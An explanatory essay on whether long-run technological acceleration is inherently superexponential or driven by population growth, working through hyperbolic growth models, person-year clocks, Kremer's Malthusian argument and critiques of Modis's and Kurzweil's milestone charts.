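# Is technological progress inherently faster than exponential, or does population growth drive it?

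## What would it mean for progress to be faster than exponential?

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce from the same labour, land and equipment. Economists write the level of technology as A, an index that nobody observes directly. For most of human history, A rose so slowly that people used much the same tools all their lives. In the past two or three centuries, it has risen noticeably within single lifetimes. Plotted over thousands of years, almost any measure connected with technology is therefore shaped like a J, nearly flat for a long time and then steep.

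Researchers disagree about why the growth rate, the proportional increase of a quantity per year, has risen. Some think technology helps to produce more technology, so progress speeds up by itself. Others think each person has ideas at a roughly steady rate, and there are now vastly more people.

### Kinds of growth

Four imaginary quantities, all starting at 1, show how differently growth can behave.

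| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential, not hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 2 |
| 400 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 500 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | 6 |
| 600 | 7 | 64 | 2,097,152 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount each century, so its growth rate falls. Exponential growth keeps a constant rate, here one doubling per century. Growth is superexponential when the rate rises, as in the fourth column, which doubles once in the first century, twice in the second and three times in the third. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the rate is proportional to the quantity's current size. In the last column, the quantity grows by about 0.17% a year when it is 1 and by 1% a year when it is 6. It stays below the linear column for four centuries but passes every finite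 number before year 600.

David Roodman, a researcher who has fitted such curves to world output, uses one formula for most of these cases. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the growth rate of a quantity y equals s × y^B, where s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic in the strict sense if B is 1. Any B above 0 sends y to infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BC is 0.55, which makes growth superexponential but not strictly hyperbolic.

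Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of the level. The rate rises for ever, but the quantity stays finite at every date. Ord also shows that a quantity cannot become infinite in finite time if improvements arrive in rounds and each round takes at least some minimum time. Nobody in this debate expects a literal infinity. Roodman and Ord both treat a predicted infinity as a sign that the formula must stop fitting at some earlier point, because innovations take time to spread or because growth runs into some limit.

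### Two tests of shape

An exponential curve looks like a J too. The exponential column rises by 63 units in six centuries, and 32 of them come in the last one. After twenty doublings, a quantity that starts at 1 is above a million, but after ten it is only 1,024, so the first half of the graph rises by about a thousandth of its height. A reader would see stagnation followed by a take-off, although the growth rate never changed. The apparent take-off also moves if the graph stops earlier or later. Hyperbolas also appear to take off, but *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) points out that no particular date on one marks a switch from slow growth to fast.

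Plotting growth on a logarithmic axis makes it easier to see whether it is faster than exponential. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, while superexponential growth still bends upward. Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, compared British output over 200 years with world output over 2,000 years. British output is J-shaped on an ordinary axis but close to straight on a logarithmic one, whereas world output bends upward on both. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found the same upward bend in world population up to 1970.

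The bend shows only that the growth rate rose, though people often infer more from it. A slow exponential followed by a faster one also gives a line that steepens. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that a one-off change of this sort around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

The other test is to time successive doublings. Under exponential growth they all take the same time, roughly 70 years divided by the growth rate in percent, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Under superexponential growth the doublings get shorter. In the hyperbolic column they take 300, 150 and 75 years, halving each time, so infinitely many fit into 600 years. World population's doublings also got shorter for most of the record. Growing from a quarter of a billion to half a billion took nearly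 seven centuries, according to Our World in Data (2025), while growing from two billion to four billion took less than fifty years, according to figures collected by the economist Michael Kremer.

Timing doublings requires only a few dated figures, so it works with incomplete records, but an error in an early figure can distort the result. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who mostly favours continuous acceleration, conceded in a reply to Garfinkel that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 could account for the apparent speed-up after that date, and that the actual error might well be larger.

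### What can stand in for technology

Both tests need a series of numbers, and there is no such series for A. Researchers make do with stand-ins.

Dated lists of inventions reach back furthest. Max Roser's timeline in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago. The control of fire comes 2.4 million years later, and several thousand years separate agriculture, writing and the wheel. After 1800 the entries are so dense that Roser had to stretch the time axis to fit them in. The futurist Ray Kurzweil drew well-known charts of acceleration from such lists. A list can show the order and spacing of inventions, but it has no unit of progress, so the wheel and the smartphone count as one entry each. Its compiler also knows recent inventions far better than ancient ones, which would crowd the recent end even if the pace had never changed.

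The performance of a single technology does have units. Stone-workers got about 10 millimetres of cutting edge from a gram of stone with some of the oldest techniques and 25 with some of the most advanced, according to Roots of Progress. This shows that there was progress in the Stone Age, but only in one craft. One technology can improve much faster than others, as computing has. The economist Charles Jones observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he attributes this to the tasks that computers have not taken over.

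Output per person comes closer to A as a whole, at least for rich countries in modern times. By Roodman's figures, it has grown in the United States at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. It cannot have grown that fast for very long before then. Roots of Progress quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer that shows why. If income was $40,000 in the year 2000 and had grown 2% a year for the previous thousand years, then income in the year 1000 was a hundredth of a cent, which nobody could have lived on. The calculation doesn't show when growth sped up or how suddenly.

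Before about 1800, however, output per person is a poor guide to technology, because better technology mostly led to more people rather than higher living standards. Living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, while technology improved and population grew enormously. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) set out to explain this combination.

### Why population stands in for technology before 1800

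Two ideas from economics connect population to invention. One is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) contrasts the design of a disk drive with the ability to add. The ability is tied to one person, and training a second person costs as much as training the first, whereas the design is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy.

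In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering to design a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. By adding a second factory and another 100 workers, it can double the storage it makes each year without a second design. If it had also doubled the engineering hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, its output of storage would have tripled. Doubling every input, including ideas, therefore more than doubles output. Similarly, a better plough can eventually be used in every field where people hear of it, so a single discovery can raise the food supply of a whole continent.

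The other idea is the Malthusian economy, in which better technology eventually supports more people rather than richer people. Suppose farmers adopt a better crop. Income per head rises and more children survive. The larger population works the same land, so each additional worker adds less output than the last. Income per head then falls until births and deaths balance again, leaving a larger population with the same standard of living as before.

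Kremer (1993) expresses this as a formula in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. If land's share of output is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, population in the long run varies with the cube of the level of technology, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Population's growth rate is then always three times technology's, so if one growth rate rises, the other does too.

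Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the idea by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Technology and population might each drive the other, so they needed a source of technological differences that population had not caused. They used the date farming began in each place and, as a source of differences in that date, the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication. More technologically advanced places had denser populations. The effect on income per person was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the pattern Malthus's theory predicts, although estimates of ancient incomes are rough, so the null result on income is less reliable than the positive result on density.

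Population is also an imperfect measure of technological progress. It can grow because people settle new land or adopt crops that others have long grown, and Garfinkel suspects that Kremer's model overstates the role of innovation for this sort of reason. The early population figures are also poorly supported. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. After 1800, population growth stopped tracking technological progress because families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

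Total output, which is population multiplied by output per person, measures progress both before and after the break, because it rises whether the gains go into more people or higher incomes. Roodman prefers it to population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity for innovation. But the early output estimates add little information to the population estimates. The series in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts with 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. DeLong (1998), whose long-run series many later writers relied on, took his population figures from Kremer and had income estimates only from 1820 on. The acceleration in ancient output is therefore largely the same evidence as the acceleration in ancient population.

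### The rival readings

Stating the disagreement precisely also requires growth per person-year, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the population at the time. A person-year is one person living for one year, so a billion people living for a decade make ten billion person-years.

On the feedback reading, growth per person-year rises as technology advances. Better instruments, printing, finance and universities let each person contribute more, so technology would keep accelerating even if the population stayed constant. Roots of Progress describes this as a flywheel in which wealth pays for research, research raises productivity, and productivity brings more wealth.

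If population growth drives progress, growth per person-year stays roughly constant. Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population size. Ten times as many people would then make technology's growth rate ten times as high, and in a Malthusian economy the better technology feeds still more people. Communication matters because it gives more people access to the same stock of ideas. If the number of people were fixed and they were already in contact, growth would be only exponential.

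Growth per person-year could also fall. In Jones (2025), growth is the product of research productivity and research effort. Productivity is falling, so effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady.

Suppose a population grows from 100 million to a billion while technology's growth rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1% a year. Growth per person-year has not changed, as the population reading requires. If the rate had reached 0.5%, each person-year would have contributed five times as much, which would favor the feedback reading. If it had reached only 0.03%, growth per person-year would have fallen by 70%, but a graph over time would still have shown technology growing three times as fast as before. Similarly, in Kremer's algebra, a Malthusian population still grows superexponentially even if each person adds a fixed amount to A, which is a shrinking proportion as A grows. An upward bend on a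 logarithmic axis is therefore compatible with constant, rising or falling growth per person-year.

A model in which technology helps produce more technology also doesn't settle whether progress is inherently faster than exponential or driven by population growth. In an example from Roodman's essay, output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology, and people reinvest part of the output in all four. Output grows from 1 to 4 in one generation and from 4 to 36 in the next. Roodman attributes the acceleration to technology, because without it output would only keep pace with the other inputs. But labour is one of those inputs, and like the others it doubles in the first generation and triples in the second.

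The two explanations matter to forecasters because they predict different futures once population stops growing. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says that if past acceleration came from the number of people rather than the size of the economy, a profound slowdown seems likely, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. According to Our World in Data (2023), the era of rapid population growth is already ending. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) studied the history of growth while trying to estimate when AI might raise world output growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate (Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Tom Davidson, who worked on that question there, argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that ideas probably get harder to find. If so, steady growth needs an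 exponentially growing population, and superexponential growth needs extra output to lead to extra people.

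## What happens to the curve when it is divided by population or plotted against human lifetimes?

A claim that technology has sped up or slowed down "per person" can be based on any of three divisions. Some writers leave the figures undivided and change the time axis instead. These four calculations measure different things, so they can show opposite trends for the same history.

### Dividing by population

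The simplest calculation divides the level of technology by the number of people, A/N. This ratio means very little because ideas are nonrival, so one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Kremer illustrates this with Belgium and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Belgium has fewer people, but it can draw on inventions from everywhere, and Kremer attributes its wealth to the skills and institutions that let it use them. In a Malthusian economy, A/N even falls as technology improves. By Kremer's cube rule, doubling A multiplies N by eight, so the ratio drops to a quarter. Output per person doesn't have this problem, because goods have to be divided among people.

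To measure how inventive people are, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, defines the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments per year divided by world population. Huebner expects this rate to rise exponentially if technology has no limit, because each generation has more existing technology to build on. If people contribute at a steady rate, it should stay flat.

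The result depends on who counts as a possible inventor. Huebner notes that the share of people who invent anything changes over time, and that dividing by something that grows faster than population makes recent decades look worse. World income per head rose 9.6-fold in the twentieth century, while population rose 3.8-fold. Dividing inventions by income per head instead of population would therefore make the century's trend look about two and a half times worse.

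Technological growth per person-year shows whether a given amount of human life still raises technology by the same proportion. In Kremer's simplest model, that proportion is constant. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) points out that the ratio of a hyperbola's growth rate to its size is also constant.

Inventions per person-year and growth per person-year can change at different rates. Suppose 10 million people make 20 inventions a year, which raise technology by 0.1%. A century later, 20 million people make 40 inventions a year and raise technology by 0.15%. Inventions per person-year have not changed and growth per calendar year has risen by half, but growth per person-year has fallen by a quarter.

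### The person-year clock

The remaining calculation measures time in person-years instead of calendar years, so a year when N people are alive counts as N person-years. The physicist Brandon Carter (2010), in *Hominid evolution*, calls this population time and credits the idea to Wells. It shows how much changed over a given number of person-years. By Carter's rough figures, the human population was about a million before our species emerged, so 100 billion person-years took 100,000 years. Eight billion people live that many person-years in about twelve and a half years.

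Holden Karnofsky used a similar axis in *Has Life Gotten Better?* to chart the quality of life since prehistory. On an ordinary time axis, the period before farming took up nearly the whole width, so Karnofsky redrew the chart with everyone who had ever lived lined up in order of birth. A logarithmic axis of years before the present would also have made room for recent centuries, but Karnofsky objected that using one assumes from the start that today is special, which the person-year clock does not require.

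Counting people gives a slightly different measure from counting the years they live. Carter estimates that a hundred person-years once covered the lives of as many as five people, most of whom died in childhood. With modern life expectancy, the same total covers fewer than two. A clock that counted births would therefore run faster in the distant past, relative to today, than one that counts person-years.

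The person-year clock has a remarkable effect on a hyperbola. Suppose population N grows over time t according to

dN/dt = N²/C

where C is a constant number of person-years. Dividing both sides by N gives a growth rate of N/C, so every additional person raises the growth rate by the same small amount.

Now let τ be the reading on the person-year clock, which is the integral of N over time. In a short interval dt, the clock advances by dτ = N dt. To find how much population grows per person-year, divide its growth per calendar year by the number of person-years in a calendar year:

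dN/dτ = (dN/dt) / (dτ/dt) = (N²/C) / N = N/C

On the new clock, the growth rate is 1/C whatever the population, so growth is exponential. The solution is N = N₀ × e^(τ/C), where N₀ is the population when the clock starts. The population doubles each time e^(τ/C) doubles, which takes C × ln 2 person-years, or about 0.69 × C.

In calendar time, the same equation gives N = C/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The table below uses C = 200 billion person-years and T = 2026, round figures close to those that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960. The last column is calculated as if people made one invention for every billion person-years.

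| Year | Population (billions) | Growth rate per year | Calendar years for the doubling | Person-years for the doubling (billions) | Inventions since year 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.1 | 0.05% | | | 0 |
| 1026 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 139 | 139 |
| 1526 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 500 | 139 | 277 |
| 1776 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 250 | 139 | 416 |
| 1901 | 1.6 | 0.8% | 125 | 139 | 555 |

The first doubling takes a thousand years, during which 139 million people are alive on average. The last takes 125 years, with an average of 1.1 billion. Growth per person-year is the same throughout, at 0.5% a year for each billion people.

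Population also no longer becomes infinite when time is measured in person-years. Each doubling takes another 139 billion person-years, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely many person-years. The formula reaches infinity in 2026 only because it fits an unlimited number of person-years into the last few calendar years before that date.

A population that grows exponentially over calendar time rises in a straight line when plotted against the total person-years lived. Each doubling takes the same number of years, but the population is twice as large during each one as during the one before, so each takes twice as many person-years. The latest doubling takes about as many person-years as all the earlier ones combined.

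Carter once assumed that population had grown exponentially, which implies that the number of people who lived in the past is only of the same order as the number living now. In *Doomsday Revisited* (Carter 2022), he recalls dropping this assumption after looking at United Nations population estimates, which fitted a hyperbola much better. On that curve, each doubling involved roughly ten billion people, and there had been something like ten doublings, so about ten times as many people had lived as were alive.

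Real doublings have been less regular than those in the table. Kremer's series has 170 million people in AD 1. If population changed evenly between the dates in the series, the next five doublings took about 1,150, 580, 146, 76 and 37 years, and contained about 249, 253, 141, 142 and 147 billion person-years. The last doubling was therefore 97% shorter than the first in years, but only about 40% shorter in person-years. Most of the acceleration in population since AD 1 disappears when time is measured in person-years.

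Doublings outside this period fit less well. On Kremer's figures, growth from 16 million to 32 million people, between roughly 2850 and 1800 BC, took only about 25 billion person-years, although the estimates for those dates are very uncertain. The latest doubling, from about 1974 to 2023, took an unusually high 290 billion or so person-years. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives the 2023 population as 8.06 billion.

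### A steady number or a steady proportion

"Each person contributes at a steady rate" can mean that people make a constant number of inventions per person-year. The running total of inventions is then a straight line when plotted against cumulative person-years, as in the last column of the table, where each doubling of population brings another 139 inventions. The same total grows faster and faster when plotted against calendar years, even though nobody becomes more inventive. It grows by about one invention every seven years before 1026 and by more than one a year after 1776.

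The phrase can also mean that each person-year raises technology by a constant proportion, so technology grows exponentially with cumulative person-years. Measured at equal intervals of person-years, it might go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, while a list of inventions that grows by a constant number would go from 1 to 2, 3 and 4.

A steady number of inventions produces steady proportional growth if each one raises A by the same percentage, such as 1%. If each invention adds the same absolute amount instead, each is a smaller proportion of what people already have, so proportional growth per person-year falls.

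Kremer calculates that, under this second assumption, a Malthusian population's growth rate would rise roughly with the two-thirds power of its size instead of in direct proportion. Doubling the population requires 1.26 times as much technology, since 1.26 cubed is 2. When technology grows by a fixed amount per person-year, each doubling of population takes 1.26 times as many person-years as the one before. But the population is also twice as large, so the doubling takes only 63% as long, and the population still grows superexponentially in calendar time.

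### Two thousand years, weighted by population

The Economist's *Two thousand years in one chart* (2011) presents a popular version of the person-year clock. It starts from the idea that if people make history, two people make twice as much of it as one. On this view, the nearly 7 billion people alive in 2011 were making history seven times as fast as the 1 billion alive in 1811. The chart weights each century by the total years people lived in it and also shows its share of economic output. Conversable Economist's *The Economist has an elegant picture* (2011) gives the shares for the most recent periods, from which the rest can be calculated.

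| Period | Share of calendar time since AD 1 | Share of years lived | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 20th century | 95% | 66% | 22% |
| 20th century | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| 2001–2010 | 0.5% | 6% | 23% |

People lived more years in total during the first ten years of the twenty-first century than during the whole of the seventeenth, according to a passage from The Economist quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Humanity's recent surge* (2011).

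Economic output still rises steeply when history is weighted by population. Output per year lived was more than ten times as high in 2001–2010 as before the twentieth century. But this compares levels of output per person, so it doesn't show whether growth per person-year rose. As long as output per person was still growing, recent periods would have a larger share of output than of years lived, even if growth per person-year had been falling. The Economist assumed that two people make twice as much history as one in order to draw the chart, so the chart isn't evidence that they do.

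The blog Simple Atheist used the same kind of clock to redate inventions and discoveries. Nearly 250 years separate Gutenberg's printing press from Newton's laws of motion, but only 66 separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the Moon landing. On the blog's clock, each gap is roughly 150 billion person-years. The match is partly luck, since the gap between gunpowder and the printing press comes to about 220 billion. Depending on the events chosen, the same method could show a steady pace, an acceleration or a slowdown.

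### When population also measures technology

Before 1800, the usual stand-in for technology is population itself. Collins points out in *More people, more ideas* that Kremer's argument depends on this. Dividing by population is therefore partly circular for that period.

Measuring technology per head is completely circular when technology is itself measured by population. If population is the index of technology, technology per head is always 1. If the index is the cube root of population, technology per head falls whenever population grows, regardless of what inventors did.

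Growth per person-year is a less circular measure. When population stands in for technology, this measure equals population's growth rate divided by population, which doesn't have to be constant. If population had grown exponentially, the ratio would have halved with every doubling of population. Its rough constancy from the 1730s to about 1990 in Kremer's series is therefore a real fact about population. The same holds for technology only if a given improvement in technology kept raising population by the same proportion.

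That condition failed during the latest population doubling, which took about twice as many person-years as each of the three doublings in Kremer's series after the 1730s. If population still measured technology, this would mean that each person-year had become half as productive. But population growth slowed because people had fewer children, which could have happened whether invention was speeding up or slowing down.

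Using population twice also magnifies errors. Suppose historians believe that there were 100 million people in AD 1 and 200 million in AD 1000, but the true figure for AD 1 was 150 million. They overestimate how much population grew and underestimate how many person-years the growth took. This single error, a factor of 1.5, makes their figure for growth per person-year about three times the true value. Christiano thought the estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by that much.

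Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring technology independently, for example with patents or dated inventions. Early figures for world output don't help much, because they are mostly population figures multiplied by a subsistence income.

### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Even if an independent measure of technology showed constant growth per person-year, population might not be the cause. Any other factor that rose in step with population would fit equally well.

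Yakovenko found, for example, that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose linearly with world population between 1700 and 2000. Over that period, dividing population's growth rate by the excess carbon dioxide plus a small constant gives about as steady a result as dividing it by population.

Yakovenko proposes that population's growth rate depends on "fitness", which includes knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Fitness in turn grows at a rate proportional to population, as Kremer assumes technology does. Yakovenko argues that after 1700 the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels can serve as the measure of fitness, so that fuel use and population drove each other upwards. He notes that other researchers had reached the same equation for population from different starting points. One began with the number of people the Earth can support. Two others were studying financial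 bubbles, with the price of an asset in place of fitness and the money invested in it in place of population.

A hyperbola can arise even when nobody affects anyone else's growth. *The HKV method of solving of replicator equations* (2012) derives one from a population of separate groups, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. Suppose that 99 people belong to a group that never grows and one person belongs to a group that grows by 1% a year. At first the whole population grows by 0.01% a year. After about 460 years the two groups are the same size, so the whole population grows by 0.5% a year, fifty times as fast. With many groups and a suitable range of rates, the total follows N = C/(T − t) exactly.

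The paper favors this explanation over one in which growth depends on contacts between all pairs of people in the world. But it is hard to believe as a literal history of the past two thousand years. If the groups kept their growth rates permanently and their total matched the worked example, more than a third of the people alive in 1926 would belong to groups growing by over 1% a year. Those groups combined would have contained about a fifth of one person in year 26. The example still proves that constant growth per person-year can appear without any invention.

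Technology can produce the same result by driving its own growth. If additional people contribute nothing to invention, technology's growth rate might depend only on the cube of its level, in direct proportion. Population in a Malthusian economy is also proportional to the cube of technology, so technology's growth rate would be proportional to population. Growth per person-year would then be constant, as it would be if people were the cause. Weaker feedback would make growth per person-year fall over time, and stronger feedback would make it rise.

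So as long as population follows technology, dividing one by the other cannot show which is driving the acceleration. Kremer does reject a model in which technology's growth rate rises with its level and does not depend on population, but he does so because it conflicts with data from the modern period, when better technology was making people richer and population had stopped keeping pace with it.

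## Do lists of great inventions show acceleration, and does it survive division by population?

Lists of inventions measure technology without using population figures, so dividing the number of inventions by population is not circular. Their weakness is that someone has to choose the entries. The lists behind the best-known charts of acceleration have only twenty or thirty entries, and they begin billions of years before the first invention.

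### The milestone lists

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, tried to date the main turning points in the history of the universe. He had drawn up an earlier list in a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics said the choice of events might be biased, so he combined thirteen lists. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and milestones from the biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis compiled the thirteenth list himself, partly because Sagan was the only other compiler who covered the twentieth century.

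The lists contain 302 dates in all. Modis sorted them into periods that get longer further back in time, choosing the lengths so that each period contained one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became one of 28 "canonical" milestones. Many of these combine several events, such as one around 1900 that covers modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane.

Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, then assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The complexity each one added is therefore inversely proportional to the gap after it. By this rule, the milestone of 1950 (the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA) added about 22 million times as much complexity as the first cells with nuclei, because the gap after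 it was 45 years and the gap after those cells was a billion. Shorter gaps mean greater complexity by definition, so the complexity figures add no evidence beyond the gaps themselves.

Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicts a profound transformation of human abilities around 2045. His "Countdown to Singularity" charts plot how many years ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the vertical axis. Agriculture, at 11,000 years ago, has a height of about 6,100 years because the next event, writing and the wheel, is at 4,900 years ago. When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line from the first stars to the Internet.

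Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a similar list at about the same time without knowing of Modis's work. It has twenty entries, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov plotted the rate at which milestones occur instead of the gaps between them. A gap of 50 years, for example, is a rate of two per century.

### Hyperbolas that end in the 2020s

Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted Modis's gaps into rates, as Panov had done, and found that a hyperbola fits much better:

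milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829, and reaches infinity in 2029. Because the constant is close to 2, each milestone comes roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029. The hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate, compared with 28% for the best exponential curve, according to Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Panov's list gives almost the same result, with a constant of 1.9 and an end date of 2027. Korotayev points out that the hyperbola fitted to world population in 1960 also ends around then. He doesn't expect infinitely fast progress, and thinks the date more likely marks the point after which change slows down.

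The close fit is less impressive than it sounds. Each milestone's successor must come before the end date, so the gap between them can't be longer than the time remaining. A gap of a billion years can follow a milestone from two billion years ago but not one from 1900. When the dates range from ten billion years ago to a few years ago, this restriction alone puts the points roughly in a straight line.

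The constant also depends largely on the length of the list. Modis's list, in the version Korotayev used, goes from 10 billion years before 2029 to 34 years before it in 26 steps. On average, each milestone is therefore 2.1 times as close to 2029 as the one before. If every step had exactly this ratio, the constant would be 1.9. Any list that covered the same span with a similar number of entries would give a similar constant.

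The end date, however, depends on the last few entries. If each milestone falls exactly halfway between the previous one and the end date, then the gap from 1775 to 1900 implies an end in 2025, 1900 to 1950 implies 2000, and 1950 to 1995 implies 2040. Panov's last gap, from 1950 to 1991, is almost the same as Modis's, which helps explain why their end dates are so close.

Modis fitted curves against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date. In the curve he calls exponential, each gap between milestones is 47% as long as the one before, so in calendar time it is also hyperbolic and reaches infinity in the early 2020s. Modis preferred a logistic curve, in which milestones were most frequent around 1990 and become rarer afterward.

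The exponential curve predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the logistic curve predicted the next in 2033. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis counted none of the five and concluded that the logistic curve was right. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counted AI as a new milestone about as important as the Internet and expected the next one around 2050. Someone who counted smartphones, gene editing and several stages of AI separately could find most of the milestones that the exponential curve predicted. The result therefore depends on how the compiler groups recent events.

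### Drum's objection

In 2005, the journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Inventions as important as the telephone or the computer obviously weren't appearing every week. Drum still agreed with Kurzweil that computers would match human intelligence.

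Kurzweil replied by email that a plot with two logarithmic axes should not be extended into the future. A logarithmic axis of years before the present never reaches zero, which is the present, so it can't show the future. He said the plot shows only that change accelerated in the past. A forecast needs an ordinary time axis, which he had used in a separate chart of how long the public took to adopt technologies such as the telephone and television.

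The reply is correct about the future, but Drum had only filled in the previous thirty years, and a line that described the past should have described those years too. It failed because the chart measures time back from the present, so a straight line implies an infinite rate of invention at whatever date the chart is drawn. Korotayev's version avoids this by measuring time back from 2029, which gives a rate for 2005 of about one milestone every twelve years. That rate is not absurd. Drum's objection therefore doesn't refute past acceleration, but it does show, as Kurzweil accepted, that the straight line is no basis for a forecast.

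### Two milestones per century per billion people

A blogger who read this exchange explained the shrinking gaps more simply, suggesting that there were more people to make the breakthroughs. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006) plots the rate of Modis's milestones and the size of the world population on the same logarithmic axes. Over the past two thousand years, the two lines have the same slope, so the rate of milestones per person stays roughly constant. The post puts this rate at about two per century per billion people, or one per 50 billion person-years.

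That figure seems too high. The table below combines Modis's dates with Kremer's population series, assuming that population changed evenly between the years in the series.

| Milestone | Approximate date | Years to next milestone | Person-years to next milestone (billions) | Milestones per century per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, city states, Buddha | 440 BC | 997 | 170 | 0.6 |
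| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | AD 560 | 901 | 260 | 0.4 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 | 170 | 0.6 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 | 140 | 0.7 |
| Electricity, radio, aeroplane | 1900 | 50 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Transistor, DNA, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 180 | 0.6 |

These figures average about one milestone per 170 billion person-years, less than a third of the blog's rate. But they support its main point, because Modis's milestones don't accelerate when measured in person-years. The last gap is 22 times shorter than the first in calendar years but about the same length in person-years.

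The blogger concluded that the effect of having more people should be removed from the data before anyone looks for a further effect of accumulated complexity. If population growth causes the acceleration, milestones should become less frequent relative to Kurzweil's forecast as population growth slows. Modis (2026) has since noticed a similar connection in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, comparing the rise and expected fall in the pace of milestones to the rise and fall in the growth rate of world population.

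The evidence is very weak, as the blogger acknowledged by calling the data "very squishy". It consists of six gaps between clusters of events, and the twentieth-century dates come mostly from Modis's own list. Moving the Renaissance milestone by a century would noticeably change two of the six results. Some of the milestones, such as the fall of Rome and the Buddha, are not inventions.

The same line also fits events from the billions of years before there were people, which human population growth can't explain. On Modis's dates, the first primates came about 84 million years after flowering plants, and the first hominids only about 26 million years after the first primates. If one line fits both periods, either some general law covers both or the line comes from the way people make lists.

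### A line that list makers can produce by themselves

Less than two weeks later, the same blogger argued for the second possibility in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006). People take less interest in older events. Someone in 1600 might have listed as many great events for the previous hundred years as people now list for the twentieth century, but today's list makers reduce most of those events to "the Reformation".

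A list maker who wants to cover a very long period and still include recent events will naturally use a logarithmic timeline, with equal space for 10 to 100 years ago, 100 to 1,000 years ago and so on. If the events are spread evenly along it, each event's age is the same multiple of the next one's. The gap between them is then a fixed fraction of the earlier event's age, which produces the straight line in Kurzweil's chart.

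To see how this works without any acceleration, suppose people have made one important invention every ten years for the past 5,120 years. A writer in the year 2000 picks ten of the 512 inventions, each half as old as the last.

| Years before 2000 | Years to next event on the list | Apparent rate per century | True rate per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 2,560 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 | 0.08 | 10 |
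| 1,280 | 640 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 640 | 320 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 320 | 160 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 160 | 80 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | | | 10 |

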